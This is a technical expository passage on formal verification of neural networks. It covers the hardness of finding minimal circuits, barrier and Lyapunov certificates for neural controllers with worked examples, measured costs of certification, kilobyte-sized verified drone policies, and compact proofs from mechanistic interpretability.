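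The complexity bound for finding a small circuit depends on whether the circuit must match the network on one input or on all of them. A single run can check a proposed circuit on one input, so deciding whether a circuit with at most k neurons exists is in NP. Checking the circuit on all inputs is a verification problem in coNP, which puts the decision problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

Ehlers's covering argument also works for the easier, one-input version. Take neurons that output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For each vertex of a hypergraph, build a chain of |E| + 1 neurons that passes a 1 from the input to the end of the chain. Add a neuron for each hyperedge that fires if at least one of its vertices' chains delivers a 1, and an output neuron that fires only if all the hyperedge neurons do. A circuit that keeps the output at 1 needs the output neuron, every hyperedge neuron and the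 complete chains of a set of vertices that covers all hyperedges. With j vertices, its size is

(|E| + 1)·j + |E| + 1,

which is one less than the size of the corresponding strategy in Ehlers's game. Finding a circuit within any constant factor of the smallest is therefore NP-hard.

In practice, researchers settle for weaker kinds of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four and illustrate them with a network that has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, so its output is x₂.

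| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | The first five | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | The first three | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | The second and fourth | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works at all | The first | 1 |

All four circuits compute x₂ and could be called "minimal", but the largest has five times as many components as the smallest. The binary search by Adolfi and colleagues finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. A greedy method, which goes through the components once and removes each one it can, produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit. That isn't true in the example, where the first component works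 alone but not together with the second. Hadad and colleagues prove that it is true under certain conditions if the circuit must tolerate a whole range of values for both the inputs and the components outside it.

The same paper also measured the trade-offs of requiring a guarantee. In one experiment, the greedy method tested each removal either on sample inputs or with a verifier, which checks that the circuit's output stays close to the network's everywhere in a small region around the chosen inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and groups of neurons called filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft). The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

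| Dataset | Size, tested on samples | Share that held across the region | Size, verified | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the verified circuits held across the region, and they were only 2 to 26 per cent larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than half a second, but most of the circuits it produced were too small to be reliable. Simas found the same effect in his digit classifier, where test data made necessary image blocks look unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues' guarantees cover only small regions around particular images, and their networks are standard vision models from verification research that don't control a robot. These results therefore don't show how small a certified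 controller can be over a whole flight.

Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets to find out how far their circuits are from the smallest. A blocking set is a group of components from which every working circuit must contain at least one. If the components are vertices and the blocking sets are hyperedges, the smallest working circuit is a smallest vertex cover, at least when adding components never breaks a circuit.

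Any list of blocking sets then gives a lower bound, because covering only some of the hyperedges can't take more vertices than covering all of them. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three components and used a solver to compute the smallest cover. In some runs the greedy circuit was as large as this bound, which proves no smaller circuit would have worked. The list of blocking sets, together with a proof that the cover is the smallest, is a minimality certificate for that circuit. But confirming each set takes a call to the verifier, and the number of sets to try grows quickly, with about 166 million groups of three in a network of 1,000 components.

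## Certificates for neural controllers and their measured size

On an explicit arena, a controller is its own certificate because a checker can visit every state. A checker can't do this for a drone, whose position and speed are real numbers, and even a million simulated flights cover only a tiny part of the possible values. To prove that the drone's controller is safe, engineers usually also need a function that assigns a number to every state and meets a few conditions. They use this function only for the proof.

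Abate calls the conditions a proof rule and the function a certificate. The rule depends on the property one wants to prove, and that property holds if some function satisfies the rule.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B with three properties:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state x.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x.
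3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0, where x′ is the state one control step later.

The system starts where B is at least zero, and no step can take it from there to a state where B is negative. A finite safety game also has such a function. If the controller always keeps the game in the winning region, B can be 1 inside that region and −1 outside it.

In continuous time there is no next step, so the third condition limits how fast B may fall. For a single robot, the rule in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) reduces to dB/dt ≥ −cB for some constant c. The maximum rate at which B may fall shrinks as B approaches zero, so B never crosses zero.

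A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. Abate compares it to stored energy, which runs down until the system comes to rest.

These conditions involve at most one time step, so a verifier needs only one copy of the policy and the physics, instead of 500 for a ten-second flight, and the result holds for flights of any length. But the conditions must still hold at every state, so each check is a network verification problem of a kind that is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

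A certificate can replace the policy. A control Lyapunov function proves only that every state has some action that decreases the function, so the controller finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The device stores no policy but must compute more while it runs. Abate also describes work by Edwards and colleagues that trains an explicit policy together with its certificate, so the controller doesn't have to solve this problem during operation.

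### The learner and the verifier

For simple physical systems, engineers often write down a Lyapunov function by hand, starting from a formula for energy. For neural policies, two programs usually search for the certificate together:

1. The learner fits a function, often a small neural network, so that the conditions hold at a finite set of sample states.
2. The verifier looks for any state at all where a condition fails.
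3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its samples and tries again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the function is a certificate.

Zhou and colleagues apply this loop to the policy as well. They first train a policy by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller. They can then change the certificate, the policy or both in response to each counterexample.

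As a small example, take a robot on a straight track with a wall 1.5 metres to either side of its target. Its position p is measured from the target, and its velocity v is in metres per step. It starts at rest, at most one metre from the target. At each step the controller changes the velocity by −p/2 − v, which gives

p′ = p + v

v′ = v − p/2 − v = −p/2.

The learner might go through these three proposals:

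| Proposed B | Counterexample (p, v) | Next state | B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p² | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 and −1.25 |
| 1 − p² − v² | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, −0.3) | 0 and −1.05 |
| 1 − (p + v)² − v² | none | | |

The first proposal leaves out velocity, so it accepts a robot that is one metre out and still moving away. The second includes velocity but rates moving away from the target as no worse than moving towards it. The third corrects this with the term (p + v)², which is larger when the robot is moving away.

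To check the third proposal, write W = (p + v)² + v², so that B = 1 − W. One step later,

W′ = (p/2 + v)² + (p/2)² = W/2.

Therefore, once W is at most 1, it stays at most 1. At the start v is 0 and p² is at most 1, so B is at least 0. For any velocity, W is at least p²/2, which is 1.125 at the walls, so B is negative there. This proves the robot never reaches a wall. W is also a Lyapunov function, because it is zero only when the robot is at rest at the target and it halves with every step.

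The controller in this example has two weights, and the certificate is a polynomial with three terms in p and v. With a neural policy, the loop may run for days without finding a certificate. That doesn't show the policy is unsafe, since a function of a different form might have worked.

### Stable systems that need complicated certificates

A stable system that always follows the same linear rule, as the robot does, has a quadratic Lyapunov function. A stable system may not have one if the environment can switch between two linear rules. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2015) studies systems whose state is a list of numbers. At each step, the environment picks a matrix from a fixed set, and the state is multiplied by it to give the next state. The system is stable if the state tends to zero whatever the environment picks.

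Ahmadi and Jungers prove that for every whole number d, there are stable systems with only two matrices, each of size 2×2, that have

- no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree d or less,
- no polytopic one with d facets or fewer, where a polytopic function is the largest of several linear functions in absolute value, and
- no piecewise quadratic one with d pieces or fewer.

One of their proofs uses Kozyakin's family of matrix pairs, which depends on a number t. As t shrinks towards zero, the systems in this family switch between stable and unstable infinitely often. For any fixed degree d, a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes exactly which pairs have a Lyapunov function of degree at most d. The values of t that satisfy this list form finitely many intervals and single points. No interval can include a value of t that gives an unstable system, so infinitely many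 of the stable systems have no Lyapunov function of degree at most d.

The same argument applies to neural certificates built from ReLU neurons, though Ahmadi and Jungers don't discuss them. For a network with a fixed number of neurons, the conditions on a Lyapunov function can also be written as polynomial equations and inequalities. So no fixed size of ReLU network is large enough to certify every stable pair of 2×2 matrices.

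In a second family of such systems, from Lagarias and Wang, one matrix turns the state clockwise by 90/k degrees and shrinks it slightly. The other keeps only the horizontal part of the state, turns it upright and enlarges it. For k = 7, in the version that Ahmadi and Jungers tested, each turn is about 13 degrees and shrinks the state by 1.3 per cent, while the other matrix enlarges it by 9.3 per cent. If the state starts upright, seven turns make it horizontal and the enlargement then restores nearly all the lost size, so the state shrinks by only 0.11 per cent over the eight steps. If the environment enlarges the state one turn too early, the state loses over 1 per cent. A Lyapunov function has to fall even along the slow eight-step cycle, and Ahmadi and Jungers found that no polynomial of degree below 24 does so. They stopped there because their solver was no longer accurate enough.

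This limit differs from the one in Ehlers's games, where a small strategy may exist but is hard to find. No small certificate of these types exists here, so the limit would hold even if P = NP. For any fixed degree, searching for Lyapunov functions that are sums of squares is manageable with semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method. Every stable system has such a function of some degree, but one can't tell from the number and size of the matrices how high that degree must be.

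A polynomial of high degree can still fit in a small file. The polynomials in this experiment have two variables and only terms of the same total degree, so one of degree 24 has 25 coefficients. The theorem also limits only certain types of certificate. Lagarias and Wang's argument about the cycle of k + 1 steps covers every k at once, and it stays the same length as the required degree rises.

### What certificates cost in 2026

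Recent measurements show that the work grows quickly when a certificate has to hold everywhere. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) certifies systems under continuous random noise that must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and at least β in the unsafe region, and falls on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region. Because V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system therefore reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

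Kong and colleagues build the verifier into the training. They divide the state space into cells and calculate how badly V could violate a condition anywhere in each cell. Training reduces the sum of these worst cases, and once the sum is zero, V is a valid certificate. During training, the program splits cells where a condition might still fail and merges neighbouring cells where it holds by a wide margin. The table shows results for one family of test systems, whose dimension can be raised without changing the type of equation.

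| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues used 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three. With the new method, each additional dimension still multiplies the number of cells by 5 to 12. If the factor stayed at six, a quadrotor with twelve dimensions would need about 100 billion cells. V is a single network regardless of the number of cells, so most of the computation goes into checking it.

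The behaviour of these systems was already fixed. When Kong and colleagues trained a policy and its certificate together, they handled systems with up to three dimensions. The hardest case, a tilt-rotor aircraft switching from near-hover to forward flight, took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

They also tried sampling a million states instead of dividing the space into cells, which took 94 seconds for a ten-dimensional system. This showed, with near-certain confidence, that a randomly sampled state has at most a 0.013 per cent chance of violating the conditions. The result is weaker because the bound on the probability of reaching the goal follows only if the conditions also hold in the small region that the samples may have missed.

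Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, certified a policy for a ten-dimensional quadrotor model in under 11 minutes. They proved contraction, which means that if two copies of the drone start in different states, the distance between them shrinks exponentially. A second neural network defines this distance. The drone can then follow any physically possible path, because its distance to a virtual drone on that path keeps shrinking.

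The check for contraction uses bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through a calculation instead of single values. This produces a 10×10 matrix in which every entry is a range. Testing every combination of smallest and largest entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10³⁰, but a theorem by Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The method divides only the roll and pitch angles into ten ranges each, which makes 100 cells.

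The way the condition is written can determine whether the check succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, the usual formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, and a rearranged formula for the same quantity gives −5 to 0. Contraction requires that the quantity is never positive, so only the rearranged formula proves contraction.

Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The policy has 2,860 weights and the network for the distance has about 3,100, so here the certificate is about as large as the controller. But it covers less than a barrier certificate would, because contraction holds only inside a certain region and the proof doesn't show that the drone stays there. In simulations, some flights left the region and came back. The proof also doesn't limit how hard the policy may drive the motors.

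Systems made of many similar parts can have certificates that don't grow with the number of parts. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, study columns of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. Each vehicle gets its own Lyapunov function. The function's next value can be at most a weighted sum of its current value and its neighbours' current values, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights must add up to less than 1. If every vehicle's weights are 0.6 for itself and 0.3 for the vehicle ahead, the largest value in the column falls by at least 10 per cent per step when there are no disturbances. The verifier checks each vehicle only against its neighbours, so under certain conditions a certificate from a short column also works for a long one.

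### Policies of a few kilobytes

Statistical tests avoid the growth with dimension by giving weaker guarantees. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) used them in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* to find out how small a verified neural policy can be. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons each to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor to a given point. On a microcontroller, the policies all take up between 0.5 and 7.5 kilobytes of memory and use less than 3 per cent of the time available for each decision.

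Their training method, an evolution strategy, makes random changes to the weights and moves them in the directions that improve the results. Training begins with a fixed set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of random disturbances. Once a policy handles them all, a statistical model checker tests it on newly drawn scenarios. Any scenario it fails is added to the training set, as in the loop between learner and verifier.

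A policy passes if the test shows, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that it fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. The simplest such test requires 459 simulated flights without a failure, because a policy that failed more than 1 per cent of the time would complete them all with a probability below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1 per cent. The required number of flights is the same for two dimensions and for twelve. But the test assumes that the disturbances are random, not chosen to make the policy fail.

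The quadrotor was the harder task. Cao and colleagues trained networks to control it directly, and also trained networks whose output they added to that of a fixed linear controller. Verification at 50 and 100 decisions per second gave these results:

| Hidden layers | Memory, network alone | Verified at 50 Hz | Verified at 100 Hz | Memory, with linear controller | Verified at both rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
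| 2×2 | 824 bytes | no | no | 1,248 bytes | yes |
| 4×4 | 1,028 bytes | no | yes | 1,452 bytes | yes |
| 8×8 | 1,524 bytes | yes | yes | 1,952 bytes | yes |
| 16×16 | 2,868 bytes | yes | yes | 3,296 bytes | yes |
| 32×32 | 7,096 bytes | yes | yes | 7,516 bytes | yes |

Among the verified policies, larger networks tended to be safe over a smaller range of starting states. Cao and colleagues say this is because good search directions are harder to find when there are more weights to change.

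The guarantees also apply only to the simulator. The combined policy, which includes a linear controller, did better in simulation than the directly trained policy, but on a real quadrotor it crashed at both rates while the directly trained policy completed its course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which they had calculated from an approximate model of the drone. In a more faithful simulation based on the manufacturer's model, the combined policy did better than the directly trained one.

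### Why a failed search is not a lower bound

The table records only what one training method found, so a verified quadrotor controller with fewer than 8×8 neurons may still exist at 50 decisions per second. A 4×4 network has well over 80 weights, and the search tried a tiny fraction of their possible values. Training can fail even when a network is large enough. Standard reinforcement learning found no verified quadrotor policy at any size, with or without the linear controller, although the evolution strategy showed that 32×32 neurons are enough.

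A lower bound has to apply to every choice of weights. For the 2×2 network, an argument like those for memory states gives a partial result. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the twelve state numbers, and the four thrusts depend only on these two sums. A drone can hover at any position and heading, which together take four numbers to describe. Two sums can't distinguish all of these hovering states, so some of them give the same sums as the goal. In those states the network outputs the same thrusts as at the goal, and the drone keeps hovering in the wrong place. Neither better training nor more neurons in the second layer can prevent this.

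Even this argument doesn't prove that a 2×2 policy must fail the test, because the drone only has to stay within its limits and reach a minimum score, not arrive exactly at the goal. The argument doesn't apply to networks with four neurons in the first layer, and a 4×4 network did pass at 100 Hz. It also doesn't apply when the linear controller is used, because that controller takes all twelve numbers as input directly.

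### Compressing a verified policy

Another way to get a small policy is to train a large one and compress it. Pruning removes weights, and quantisation rounds them to fewer digits. Both produce a different controller, so a guarantee for the original no longer applies. Cao and colleagues point out that the same is true of any approximation made after verification.

The controller for the robot on the track has the weights −1/2 and −1. Rounding the first to −1 changes the next velocity from −p/2 to −p. A robot that starts one metre to the right of its target then swings to one metre on the left and back every six steps, forever. It still doesn't hit a wall, but the proof that it comes to rest no longer holds.

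If the guarantee is statistical, the solution is to test the compressed policy again. A certificate such as W can sometimes remain valid after compression if it has some margin. Zhou and colleagues use such a margin in their work on vehicle columns to allow for errors in their model. If the real next state is always within ε of the predicted one, and the Lyapunov function changes by at most L per unit of distance, it is enough to show that the function falls by an additional L·ε in the model.

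The same reasoning covers rounding. The robot's barrier certificate still works if each new velocity is off by up to 0.2 metres per step. Rounding the weight from −0.5 to −0.6 changes the velocity by at most 0.15 in the region where B is at least zero, so the old certificate also proves that the rounded controller avoids the walls. Rounding it to −1 could change the velocity by 0.7, which is too much for the certificate to prove that the controller avoids them.

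### Shorter proofs of weaker claims

A proof can also be shorter if it claims less. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on small transformers that read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They aimed to prove, with as little computation as possible, that a network is right on at least a certain share of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

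The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network works. The network attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on 151 trained networks. The table gives average results for four of the strategies.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
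| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two large matrices with simple approximations | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first. It works because these networks combine their inputs in a way that guarantees a right answer on the original input if they are right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. The strategies that take even less computation stop checking combinations and assume the worst about whatever they leave out. A network's true accuracy is the same in every row, but the proofs differ in how much of it they can establish.

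Even the 95.3 per cent bound leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. That may be acceptable for a claim about average accuracy, but not for a controller in a safety game.

A short proof can establish more accuracy when its simplifications fit the network better. Gross and colleagues approximate one matrix by its single strongest pattern, and for proofs of the same length, the bounds are better when the network's matrix is closer to that pattern. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a similar result by Wu and colleagues, who found that a more detailed explanation of networks that learned group operations gave a better bound without lengthening the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of explanations of neural networks.

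The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is noise with no recognisable pattern. Small errors in different parts of a network largely cancel out, but a proof that doesn't explain why they cancel has to assume that they all add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and then multiplied them, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made it too loose to prove anything.

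*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, which is that people have had to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is an additional network that describes the activity in all layers of a model with one shared list of features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The proof goes through the layers one at a time, and the bound on the error after each layer is

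new error ≤ K · (previous error) + (error added by this layer),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound after 20 layers would exceed 10,000. For complete models, the resulting proofs are still too weak to establish anything, although the bounds for a single layer are informative.

Part of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at the same time. The paper therefore trains crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the penalty raised the strongest feature's share of the input to a neuron from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder described the model almost as accurately as before. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92 per cent but made the description about 25 per cent less accurate.
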